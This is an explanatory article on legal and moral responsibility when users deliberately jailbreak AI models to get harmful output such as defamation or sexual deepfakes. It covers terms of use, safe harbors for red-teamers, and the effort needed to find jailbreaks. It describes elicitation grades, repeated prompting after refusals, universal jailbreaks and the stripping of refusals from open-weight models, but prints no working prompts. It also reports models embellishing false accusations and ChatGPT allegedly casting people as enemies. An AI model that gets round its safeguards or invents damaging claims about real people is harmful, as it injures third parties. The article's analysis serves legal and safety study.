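# Who bears responsibility when a user deliberately elicits harmful output from an AI model

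## The people involved and the kinds of responsibility

Companies that train chatbots and image generators try to prevent some output, such as sexual images of real people, instructions for weapons and false accusations of crime. Some users deliberately seek this output anyway. Elicitation means getting a model to produce a particular output through the content and wording of a request. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. If the output harms someone, the user who asked for it and the company that built the model may both be responsible. Few courts have ruled on such cases, and lawyers mostly reason from older rules about contracts, negligence, defective products and crime.

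In one hypothetical case, a man asks a chatbot to write a false story that his neighbor stole money from a youth football club. The chatbot refuses, but he persists, and after a dozen messages he has a fluent account of the theft with a made-up newspaper quotation. He posts it on a local web page, and the neighbor loses his place as the club's treasurer. In another hypothetical case, a chatbot safety researcher sends the same messages and gets much the same text. She doesn't post it. She reports the weakness to the company and leaves out the neighbor's name.

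Both users broke the terms they accepted when they opened their accounts, which forbid bypassing the chatbot's safeguards, but only the man harmed anyone. Judging them by the bypass alone would mean treating them alike. Asking only which user did wrong also leaves out the company whose model wrote the accusation.

### The parties and the basic terms

The man and the researcher are users. The developer is the company that trained the model, and the provider is the company that runs the service. These are often the same company, but a bank or shop may be the provider if it puts another firm's model behind its own chat window. The neighbor is a third party who never asked for the output or accepted any terms of use.

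Legal writers use different labels for the companies. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for criminal lawyers, distinguishes the creator of a model, the operator (a creator that also hosts the model for users) and the integrator, which builds someone else's model into its own service. The EU's AI Act mostly uses "provider" for the company that develops a system, so readers comparing documents have to check which company each term refers to. The labels matter because the companies have different degrees of control. A company that hosts the service can monitor conversations and add restrictions, while a company that only trained the model may be able to do neither.

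A safeguard is any measure that a developer or provider takes to stop a model from producing certain output. The developer may train the model to refuse some requests, give it standing instructions that apply before the user's first message, or run separate filters on its input and output. No safeguard is completely reliable, and Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) point out in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that models of this kind rarely come with any theoretical guarantee of safe output. A successful jailbreak therefore does not prove that the developer was careless, though a developer that had a safeguard may still have been careless if the safeguard was weak.

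The acceptable-use clause of the terms of use lists what users may not do with a model. It can forbid results, such as defaming people, or methods, such as bypassing safeguards. Both users broke a circumvention ban, a clause that forbids bypassing safeguards regardless of the user's purpose or the model's output.

The researcher was red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find and fix its weaknesses. Developers do this before they release a model, and outsiders do it afterwards, on models that millions of people already use. Henderson and colleagues describe testers who try to elicit anything from invented accusations against real people to instructions for a nuclear weapon. A tester and an abuser can send identical messages. They differ in their purpose and in what they do with the output, and a company that reads only the messages can observe neither.

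A safe harbor is a commitment or law that protects people from lawsuits or account bans if they follow stated rules. In 2024 the Knight First Amendment Institute published a proposal by a group of AI researchers for a legal safe harbor, in which companies would promise not to sue good-faith testers, and a technical one, in which they would not close the testers' accounts. Both would apply only if testers obeyed the law and reported flaws responsibly. The researcher in the invented case would have a good claim to that protection, but the man would have none, even if he called his messages research, because he published the accusation.

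### Five kinds of responsibility

**Moral blame** does not require a court ruling. Philosophers usually ask whether a person had control over what happened and knew what they were doing. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* treats these as the two conditions that are hard to meet when an AI system is opaque. Blame leads to criticism, a duty to apologize and lost trust. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault, divides blame into four questions: whether a party contributed to the harm, whether it did so intentionally, whether it should have prevented the harm, and whether it could have done so with reasonable effort. Participants considered these separately for the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. For the man, the answer to all four is yes. The developer contributed to the harm but did not intend it, and the other two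 answers depend on how well it knew of the weakness and how hard the weakness would have been to fix.

Some writers fear that AI leaves a "responsibility gap", a harm for which nobody is responsible. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, traces the phrase to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that manufacturers cannot foresee what a learning machine will do. Kiener takes the opposite view and speaks of responsibility abundance. Whichever view is right about machines that act on their own, deliberate elicitation is a poor example of a gap, because the user knows what they want and keeps going until they get it.

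**Breach of contract** requires an agreement and a broken term, but not harm, so the researcher is in breach as clearly as the man is. The company may close the account, and its terms may also let it sue. However, a contract settles matters only between those who made it. The neighbor signed nothing, so the man's agreement with the company cannot take away a claim that the neighbor would otherwise have. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), one of several works to note this limit, records that providers' terms make users responsible for output, but concludes that some legal responsibility must still lie with the provider.

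**Civil liability** means paying compensation to the person harmed, and negligence is the most general route. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement of July 2026, applies the ordinary English rules to AI. According to the summary in A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this caused a sufficiently foreseeable loss. The statement does not bind any court. It deals with harm that the defendant did not cause on purpose, so it bears more on the developer's position than on the man's.

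Product liability is strict, meaning that the maker is liable for harm caused by a defect in the product even if it was not careless. In England, according to A&O Shearman, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 will seldom apply to AI that is not built into a physical object, and it covers only death, personal injury and damage to private property. The neighbor's claim fails on both counts, because the chatbot is software and the harm is to his reputation. The EU has gone further by bringing AI systems under strict liability in its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, according to Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake?*

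The claim that best fits the neighbor's case is defamation, which means publishing a false statement that harms someone's reputation. Henderson and colleagues explain that in American law telling one other person counts as publishing, so a user who passes an output on has published it too. They add that the model's response to a user defames no one if that user understands that the text is not factual. On that view, the man's post defamed the neighbor, but neither conversation did. The researcher was also prudent to leave the name out of her report, because a report goes to other people.

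**Criminal guilt** generally requires a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, and it can lead to a fine or prison. According to Just Security's guide, the user's case is simple because help from an AI model does not reduce the user's guilt, any more than help from a human accomplice would. To convict a company that supplied the tool, American prosecutors usually have to prove that it meant to assist the crime. In one of two prosecutions the guide compares, officers of Backpage, a classified-advertising site, went to prison or faced it after evidence that staff had edited prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on getting past moderation.

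Two of them pleaded guilty, and prosecutors won convictions against three more at trial. Prosecutors accused FedEx of shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings, but dropped the case four days into the trial. A general-purpose chatbot with ordinary safeguards is much more like FedEx than like the convicted defendants.

Developers can still be criminally liable. ComplexDiscovery reports that a Shanghai court sentenced the developers of the app Alien Chat, who had themselves configured an AI system to bypass its safeguards. Krook proposes new criminal offenses for users who knowingly bypass guardrails. The proposal responds to AI agents that hire people to carry out crimes, but an offense based on the bypass alone would also apply to researchers unless legislators exempted them.

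**Duties to a regulator** fall mainly on companies, and an authority can enforce them before anyone gets hurt, through measures such as investigations, orders and fines. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. *AI and the Law* (2025) describes the code of practice that the EU published alongside them as guidance on complying with the AI Act and managing risks. The man has no duties under those rules, but the developer may have to explain to a regulator how it had prepared for conversations like his.

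### Why blaming the user does not clear the developer

Different people can bear these five kinds of responsibility for the same output. One person's blame does not shrink because others are also to blame. The man's spite does not lessen the developer's blame for leaving a known weakness open, nor does that weakness lessen his. Compensation is different because the neighbor should not collect twice for the same loss, and a court may have to divide the amount owed among those liable. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) warns against treating liability as a yes-or-no question.

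In recent American disputes, both users and a company have come under scrutiny. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported in June that Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, after two shootings whose alleged gunmen had reportedly asked the chatbot questions while planning their crimes. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a private suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known about the attack beforehand and had no duty to warn anyone. The shooter's guilt would not settle these arguments, because they concern OpenAI's own knowledge and duties.

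Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's conclusion that, under English law, a developer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was "obviously dangerous" or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the model's purpose, the more extreme the facts would have to be for the developer to be liable. The taskforce compares the developer of a general-purpose model to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers will commit violent crimes. A&O Shearman's lawyers doubt the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage.

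Both exceptions depend on the developer's product and conduct. Proof that the man behaved badly doesn't settle whether the company should have stopped him. Henderson and colleagues reach a similar position for American law. Building an elaborate jailbreak may count as a superseding cause, a later act that breaks the legal link between the developer and the harm, and the case for holding the user liable grows stronger the more effort they put in. The neighbor could still argue in a negligence claim that reasonable precautions would have prevented the manipulation.

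### Judging a case, writing a rule, testing a model

A person who tests a model needs to know in advance whether the terms of use forbid the test, whether a safe harbor covers it, and what to do with any harmful output. Someone who drafts terms of use or a statute has to choose whether to forbid the method, the result or both. The drafter can check the wording against the invented pair, the researcher and the man, and if it covers both, that should be intentional.

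Anyone judging a case, whether in court, at an insurer or on a company's appeals team, has to assess each party separately for each kind of responsibility. To do that, they need to know what the user typed, what the model returned and who passed the output on.

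## Establishing how the output was obtained

The false story about the neighbor could have come from one careless question or from a week of trying to get around the safeguards. Liability depends partly on how much effort the user made and what chance the developer had to prevent the misuse, and nobody can judge either without knowing what the user and the model wrote to each other.

### Five grades of elicitation

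The table ranks elicitation by how much the user did to get the output. "Intent" here means intent to get that output, not intent to hurt someone.

| Grade | What the user did | The user's intent | The safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain request | Asked openly, and the model complied | Wanted the output, but may not have known that the rules forbade it | Missing, or failed at its easiest task |
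| 2. Disguised purpose | Gave a false reason for asking | Probably expected an honest request to fail | Weak if a flimsy pretext worked; a good lie might fool a careful person too |
| 3. Repeated attempts | Kept asking after refusals | Knew that the model was supposed to refuse | Recognized the request but did not hold |
| 4. Purpose-built jailbreak | Used an input designed to defeat the safeguards | Set out to defeat them | Weak if the technique was already public, perhaps strong if it was new |
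| 5. Tampering | Misused an account or altered the model itself | Clearest of all | Refusals hardly matter; account security and the decision to release the model do |

One conversation can pass through several grades, so an investigator should record both the grade the user reached and the lowest grade that would have been enough. A user may spend an evening on an elaborate jailbreak to get text that the model would have written on request. That effort is good evidence against the user, but it doesn't show that the safeguard was strong. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, describes how the institute's testers got direct answers to some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

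The man and the researcher in the invented case both reached the third grade, so telling them apart takes evidence from outside the chat, such as her test plan or his post.

Failed attempts belong in the record too, because the number of attempts matters to both sides. The company can argue that every refusal was a warning to the user, while the neighbor can argue that a safeguard that fails after a dozen messages was a poor one.

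A user who jailbreaks a model may have built the technique or copied it. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that includes "discoverability". A technique that is already public gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero. The scale covers only cybersecurity, but the distinction is useful in other areas. Copying a public jailbreak shows much the same intent as building a new one, but its success reflects far worse on the company if the company had time to block it.

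Tampering with a model is easiest when the developer has released its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. According to the AI Security Institute, basic techniques cheaply remove the trained refusals from these open-weight models, users can disable any extra filters, and the developer cannot patch copies it does not host. The user is not always the one who tampered with the model. The developers of the app Alien Chat had bypassed the safeguards themselves, and a user of such an app might get forbidden output with a plain request.

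### What the model and the company did

The investigator should compare the request with the output line by line to find any harmful content the user didn't ask for. In the invented case, the man may have asked for the made-up newspaper quotation. If he asked only for a story about a theft, the model added the detail that made the lie believable. A suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide by a user, Stein-Erik Soelberg, alleges similar additions. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025), the complaint describes ChatGPT portraying people he had mentioned, including delivery drivers, as enemies.

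Whether the model refused first also matters. A refusal suggests that the developer had foreseen this kind of request, and it puts the user on notice, but it isn't conclusive because models refuse harmless requests too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which SecureBio, an outside evaluator, sent the model harmful and harmless biology requests with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones.

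Responsibility also depends on whether the developer already knew of the weakness. The relevant dates are when someone first reported it, when the developer changed the safeguard, and when the user's conversation took place. If a tester had reported the weakness three months before the conversation, the developer is in a much worse position than if nobody had found it.

The company's advertising can also weaken its claim that the user misused the product. A provider that advertises an image generator as able to make sexual images can hardly claim that it didn't expect users to ask for them. Companies change their product pages, so the investigator needs a copy from the time of the request.

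### Rare per request, near certain across a user base

Suppose a forbidden request slips through once in 1,000 tries. Each try then fails with probability 0.999. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of another, all *n* of them fail with probability 0.999^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.999^*n*.

If each try independently has a 0.1% chance of eliciting harmful output, the chance of at least one success is about 1.2% in a dozen tries, about 63% in 1,000, and about 95% in 3,000. A million tries give about 1,000 successes on average. OpenAI scores its tests of repeated attacks on the same principle, so a model passes only if it resists every attempt.

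A popular service can receive a million attempts to elicit forbidden output, even if no user makes more than a few. Almost everyone who tries once will fail, but the company can be practically certain that some attempts will succeed. If about 1,000 succeed, a safeguard ten times better would still let through about 100.

If 1,000 out of a million attempts to elicit harmful output succeed, one success is weak evidence that the company was careless, but the company cannot call it unforeseeable just because any single attempt was unlikely to work. To judge the safeguard, a court needs its failure rate and some idea of what lowering that rate would have required. The court can't get the rate from the case before it, because a lawsuit starts from one of the 1,000 successes, and the other 999,000 attempts give nobody a reason to sue.

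The 63% figure assumes that tries are independent. Suppose 1,000 users each try 1,000 times. At a rate of one success per 1,000 tries, the expected total is 1,000 successes, whether or not the tries are independent. If they are independent, about 632 users succeed at least once. But if each user repeats a single wording that no one else uses, and one wording always works while the others never do, all 1,000 successes belong to one user. Real models fall between these extremes, since their answers vary from one try to the next but some wordings also work better than others. Whenever users' chances differ in this way, the formula overstates how many of them succeed at least once.

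A user who learns from each refusal has better odds of getting harmful output on the twelfth try than on the first. Once somebody posts a working jailbreak, thousands of people can succeed on their first attempt. The company can lower the odds by fixing the weakness or acting against the account. In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI counts repeated attempts among the signs that can lead it to restrict or ban a user.

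### How much expert effort a bypass takes

The main official figures come from the AI Security Institute, whose experts attack models in cooperation with the developers. Its December 2025 report compares the safeguards against biological misuse in two systems released six months apart. An expert defeated the first in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Defeating the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times the effort, and required a new jailbreak. By then, the institute had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system it had tested.

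A newer figure, six hours, is close to the higher of these. OpenAI reports in its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 that the institute's experts took that long to develop a universal jailbreak against the model's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. A company's record that it changed a safeguard on a certain date therefore does not prove that the change worked.

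These hours are how long specialists need to develop a reusable bypass in some of the most heavily defended subjects. Someone who wants a single false accusation may need far less time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, Davies says one model took his team about five hours for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Across providers, the time for recent models ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours, though he calls time a "pretty rough" measure. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. None of these figures is specific to defamation or sexual images, so a lawyer could not use the seven-hour figure to show how hard the man must have worked.

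The research nonprofit FAR.AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that finding a universal jailbreak costs $58 for Grok 4.5, the weakest of four models. It found none for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

OpenAI reports that in another test GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of adversarial prompts about high-risk biology, while GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. Sol probably did much worse than in FAR.AI's test because OpenAI ran it without its usual filters and used prompts designed to defeat OpenAI's earlier models. An investigator therefore has to find out which layers of protection were running when the user made the request. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak for GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, although OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for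 any model of this kind.

### Logs, excerpts and reruns

Usually only the provider can have the full record, including the model version, the failed attempts and any warnings its filters raised. The user may have a copy of the chat or may have deleted it, and the neighbor has only the post. Even a claimant closely connected to the user can have trouble getting the rest of the record. Axios reports that in the Soelberg case, the estate that is suing alleges that OpenAI refuses to provide the full chat logs.

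Sometimes no log exists, for example because a business customer has an agreement under which OpenAI does not retain its data. When The New York Times and other plaintiffs in a copyright case asked a court to make OpenAI keep all user content, the company told customers that the demand affected ordinary ChatGPT accounts but not data covered by those agreements. *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI* (Gross, 2026) reports that in May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to erase, and that in January 2026 another judge upheld a separate order to hand over logs. OpenAI had fought that disclosure, arguing in a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. A claimant in an elicitation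 case can avoid most of that objection by asking early that logs from particular accounts and dates be preserved.

Excerpts can mislead even when every word is genuine. In the suit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI complains in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family quoted "selective portions" of his chats. The company filed the transcripts under seal, which protects private material but leaves outsiders dependent on what the parties choose to quote. The family later elected to keep only part of them sealed. Each side can also cite counts from the chats. OpenAI's lawyers say ChatGPT directed Raine to support more than 100 times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, while Fortune (2025) reports that the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Raine mentioned it 213 times. Interpreting these counts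 requires reading the whole conversation in order.

Screenshots are easy to fake, so an investigator will want to know whether the same request produces the output again. Failing to reproduce it proves little, because two people can send the same words and get different answers. Companies update their models, and OpenAI applies stricter refusal rules to accounts it considers high-risk. The result also depends on chance. If a request succeeds once in 1,000 tries, 100 independent reruns will all fail about 90% of the time. As a rule of thumb, *n* failures in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 reruns. Reproducing the output is more informative. If a plain request works in 30 of 100 reruns on the same version with the same settings, the safeguard was weak, regardless of how hard the user tried to get around it.

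OpenAI asks its outside testers to submit every step of an attack so that others can reproduce it. A court needs the same material, along with the date, the exact model version, the settings and the number of failed attempts. The provider is best placed to rerun the requests, ideally with the other side's expert present, because anyone else who repeats them may violate the ban on circumvention in the terms of use they agreed to. Nobody should rerun a request for an image that it is a crime to create or possess.

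## What the terms of use forbid, and whom they bind

After obtaining the conversation, an investigator next needs the terms of use that were in force the day it took place. They show which of the company's rules the user broke, and they may include a promise that the user will pay for the consequences. But they are a contract only if the user agreed to them. In 2026 two federal judges in California refused to hold users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to its terms because the sign-up page had not made the terms conspicuous enough.

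### Bans on content, bypassing and testing

An acceptable-use clause can forbid testing itself, as well as harmful content and the bypassing of safeguards. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid all three. The banned uses include defamation, non-consensual intimate content, "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". OpenAI's summary of that month's changes, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), mentions neither testing nor circumvention, so both bans probably come from an earlier version.

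Neither Anthropic's *Usage Policy* nor SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) has a separate ban on testing. The SpaceXSI policy, which took effect on 14 August, is xAI's policy under a new company name. The table compares the three texts, using the false story about the neighbor as the test case for content.

| Company | Content ban closest to the false story | Circumvention ban | Ban on testing | Exception |
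|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Using the services for defamation or harassment | "Circumventing our safeguards" | "Unsolicited safety testing" | Case by case, for approved partners |
| Anthropic | Creating or spreading deceptive information about a person | Intentionally bypassing guardrails, for example by jailbreaking | None by name | Prior authorization |
| SpaceXSI (xAI) | Defaming people, or depicting a person in a defamatory manner | Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, bypassing protective measures | None by name | Official red team, or written consent |

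The content bans differ on whether producing the text is enough to break them. OpenAI forbids using its services "for" defamation, and the researcher in the invented case defamed nobody, because she kept the neighbor's name out of her report. Anthropic forbids creating deceptive information about a person as well as spreading it, and xAI forbids the depiction itself, so both bans, read literally, cover her private test. The man broke the content rules of all three companies.

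xAI's circumvention ban is the widest. The policy does not define "adversarial prompting", which could cover any request that someone writes to see whether the model will fail. xAI also places it under the instruction to comply with the law, although a contract cannot make something illegal by listing it there.

OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing applies even when the tester bypasses no safeguard. A researcher who sends 200 openly worded forbidden requests and counts the refusals has tested the model's safety, and unless OpenAI invited her, the test was presumably unsolicited. The same policy permits "model evaluation and benchmarking", but it does so in a passage about training rival models, so the permission may mean only that benchmarking does not count as forbidden training. A benchmark that measures refusals is both an evaluation and a safety test, and the policy does not specify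 which rule prevails.

All three companies make exceptions, but only for people who get permission first. Each of OpenAI's exceptions covers a particular partner, use and set of conditions, and the only example in its policy is national security work. Anthropic exempts some security research that uses Claude to examine other systems, provided the researchers own those systems or may lawfully test them. Testing Claude's own guardrails, including by jailbreaking it to find harmful output, still needs authorization. Anthropic also invites users to report harmful output and notes that running into a block is not in itself a violation, so someone who comes across harmful output by accident can report it without having broken the circumvention ban.

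xAI's exception has a drafting flaw. It is attached to the sentence "Don't circumvent safeguards", while the ban on jailbreaking and adversarial prompting appears much earlier with no exception beside it. Consent from the company presumably covers both, but a careful tester would ask for a letter that names both. None of the three policies exempts good-faith research as such, and that is the gap that the safe harbor proposed in 2024 would fill.

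### How xAI's wording grew

xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024), dated 23 December 2024, lists 11 examples of banned uses under two headings, and then asks users to respect guardrails. It does not mention jailbreaking. Users must not circumvent safeguards unless they belong to an official red team "or otherwise have our official blessing". Ten days later, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) added a ban on depicting people "in a pornographic manner" and kept the exception unchanged.

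By August 2026, xAI had supplemented its single sentence about safeguards with explicit bans on jailbreaking, prompt injection, the circumvention of "safety mitigations", and websites that sell violating output. The "official blessing" has become "official written consent", so an employee's spoken approval no longer protects a tester. The content rules now also ban "undressing or nudifying real persons". This plainly covers an edited photo that puts a real woman in a bikini, which might not have counted as pornographic under the 2025 wording.

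More detailed wording gives users fairer warning. It also makes it harder for the company to argue that it never expected such requests, because banning a use shows that someone at the company thought of it. The version of the terms matters to an investigator because xAI could not sue a user in contract for breaking a rule that it added after he made the image.

### Who answers for output under the terms

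*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), the widest recent comparison, examines the terms that a consumer in the EU would encounter for six services: Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The researchers left Meta and xAI for later work. They used a list of 59 questions to analyse 21 documents archived on 6 November 2025, with two annotators coding each service. In 86 cases, about a quarter of all the answers, one annotator had missed something or the two had recorded different things. They resolved these cases with a colleague who had experience of legal terms.

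This disagreement suggests that the documents are hard to read, but the main finding does not depend on borderline readings. All six sets of terms make the user liable for output, particularly when third parties complain, and none makes the provider liable. All six let the provider suspend or terminate an account for violations, but none specifies which violations lead to which penalty. An earlier study of 13 providers by Edwards and colleagues, cited by Pandit and colleagues, found that the terms assigned the risks of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content unconditionally to the user.

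Every set of terms in the study except Google's explicitly banned jailbreaking and reverse engineering. That exception doesn't mean Google permits jailbreaking Gemini. The study counted only documents that a company's terms expressly incorporate, so a ban may well appear elsewhere in Google's rules. Mistral's terms contained another rule that matters to testers, which barred customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required them to.

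Pandit and colleagues object that users are liable for output they cannot control. The provider chooses the training data, adds its own instructions to each request and gives users no guidance on how to keep the output within the rules. The objection is strong for someone who asks an innocent question about a neighbor and gets a libel, but much weaker for the man in the invented case, who wanted the libel and kept asking until he got it. The terms treat both users alike. A drafter could answer the objection by limiting users' liability to output they sought.

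Courts also may not enforce terms as companies write them. Under the EU's directive on unfair contract terms, a term is unfair and does not bind the consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Pandit and colleagues consider the terms they studied potentially unfair by that test. In the United States, Henderson and Lemley (2025) warn policymakers not to take AI terms of use at face value before courts have tested them. They accept that weaker terms would leave developers with fewer tools against misuse, but they would prefer that legislatures, rather than companies, decide which uses of AI to forbid.

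### What a company can do about a breach

A company usually penalizes a violation by closing the user's account, which it can do without going to court. Anthropic reserves the right to warn users or slow down their access before it suspends them, and OpenAI lets users appeal. For the researcher, losing the account is the realistic danger, because it ends her project even if she could have won a dispute over what the terms mean.

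A lawsuit for breach may not be worth bringing, because damages generally compensate for a loss. The researcher's dozen messages cost the company almost nothing, so suing her would bring in little money even though she clearly breached the terms. The man's post could lead to a larger loss, because the neighbor might sue the company over it, and the company could then try to recover the cost of that claim from him.

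An acceptable-use clause can also be evidence that the user knew the output was forbidden. That evidence is weak if users don't read the terms, and Pandit and colleagues cite research showing that consumers mostly don't. The model's refusals were a better warning to the man, because he certainly saw them.

### Users who never agreed

American courts sort online contracts by how the user supposedly accepts them. With a clickwrap, the user has to tick a box or press a button that expressly signals agreement, and courts routinely enforce it. With a browsewrap, the company treats mere use of the site as agreement, and courts generally refuse to enforce it against someone who did not know of the terms. A sign-in wrap falls in between, with a notice on the sign-up page telling users that by continuing they accept the terms. In California's federal courts, a user who never saw the terms is bound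 by a sign-in wrap only if the notice was reasonably conspicuous and the user then did something that unambiguously showed agreement.

Grok's notice failed that test on 13 August 2026 in *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a privacy suit that xAI wanted to move to Texas under its terms. According to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid*, the sign-up page had four sign-up buttons on a black background, followed by a line for people who already had an account, empty space, and, at the bottom, a gray sentence with the terms linked in white. Judge Beth Labson Freeman reasoned that a new user would choose a button and have no reason to read further. xAI argued that Skaggs had agreed again each time he sent a message, because the chat screen also carried a notice. The judge found that notice even harder to see because it was at the bottom of the page, far below the text box, and its links were not underlined.

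xAI did win one point. Skaggs had opened an account when he didn't need one and had used it for sensitive questions, so the judge thought that he should have expected some terms to apply. That expectation could not make up for a notice he had no reason to see. The law professor Goldman, in *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, thinks the defects would have been trivially easy to fix, for instance by putting the notice above the buttons or requiring a second click.

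The second ruling came on 22 October, in a suit by Devin Rose over the automatic renewal of a $30 monthly subscription. xAI wanted to send the dispute to private arbitration. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) reports that Judge Noël Wise refused because the notice on the sign-up page was not conspicuous enough when Rose opened his account in March 2025. *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (Goldman, 2026) shows that she largely followed the reasoning in *Skaggs*. She added that xAI let people create accounts without checking that they knew of the terms, let alone accepted them.

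Both rulings concern clauses about where and how to bring a dispute, but their reasoning extends to other clauses, because a user who never accepted the terms has not promised to obey the circumvention ban or to cover the company's losses either. The rulings do not free every Grok user. Anyone who read the terms before continuing is in a different position, and in two of the earlier cases that xAI relied on, the plaintiffs had conceded that they saw the terms. Oddly, this means that in the invented pair, a researcher who studies the policy before she starts, and notes in her test plan that she did, is more surely bound by it than a man who never scrolled down.

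A week before the ruling for Rose, however, a New York federal judge enforced the terms of X, a social network in the same group as xAI, against a user named Chen. X's sign-up page had a blue, underlined link to the terms close to the button, and Chen had later clicked "Got it" on a notice of updated terms. Goldman doubts that clicking "Got it" amounts to accepting an offer, and notes that Chen had no lawyer to argue the point.

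Companies that revise their rules as often as xAI does may also have trouble enforcing the changes. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective 10 April, reserve the right to modify the terms and treat use of the service as agreement. In *Trimble v. Entrata*, decided two days before *Skaggs*, a federal appeals court refused to enforce the arbitration clause in a rent-payment site's terms, even though tenants had ticked a box to accept them, because the company could change the clause at will without telling anyone. The decision rests on Maryland law and does not address AI, but a company that wants to enforce a new ban on jailbreaking should tell its users about the change and keep proof that it did.

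Companies often have trouble proving that users agreed to their terms. In another suit against xAI, KQED reports, the company argues that three X users each clicked "Got it" twice and kept using their accounts. The users' lawyers reply that xAI has produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens and has not specified which screen each plaintiff saw. A mandatory checkbox and a dated record of each click would avoid most of these arguments.

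### Third parties, and victims with accounts

Terms that make the man solely responsible for output do not bind the neighbor, who never accepted them and can still sue the company.

Many victims do have accounts, however, and a company can try to enforce its terms against them. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, had an account on X. She sued xAI in New York over explicit images of her that she says Grok generated. The company responded by suing her in Texas for breach of contract, claiming that she had broken its terms by suing in New York, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v St Clair* (2026). Her lawyers called this "jurisdictional bullying".

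St. Clair had conceded that she saw the terms, and in June the New York court enforced the clause that sends disputes to Texas. In July the judge refused to delay the transfer while St. Clair asked an appeals court to intervene, according to the Mealey's article *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). In September, however, a California judge denied xAI's request to pause a proposed class action by women over sexual deepfakes or move it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports.

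The terms of a victim's own account can determine where the case is heard, and perhaps whether a jury hears it, but they don't make the victim responsible for someone else's request. If the neighbor once signed up for the same chatbot to plan a holiday, the company may be able to choose the court, but he has broken no rule and caused no loss that an indemnity clause could cover.

### xAI v. Harwood

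On 14 July 2026 xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The company alleges that he used Grok to create child sexual abuse material. *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (Brittain, 2026) calls the case one of the first that an AI company has brought against a user for generating explicit material. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as apparently the first over what a company's own system produced.

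According to CNN, the complaint alleges that Harwood opened several accounts and entered "misleading prompts" to get around built-in safeguards, and that he made explicit images of adults as well as children. xAI treats this as a breach of its terms of service and acceptable-use policy. Stanciuc reports that the 12-page complaint asks for unspecified damages and a permanent injunction.

The allegation that the prompts were engineered matters less to the breach claim than to xAI's portrayal of Grok as a product with working safeguards that a determined man defeated. Even the December 2024 policy banned the sexualization of children, so a user who got such images with a plain request would also have broken the rules. Only the logs can show whether xAI's portrayal is accurate. If openly worded requests would have produced the same images, the content ban would still support the suit, but the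 portrayal would be false.

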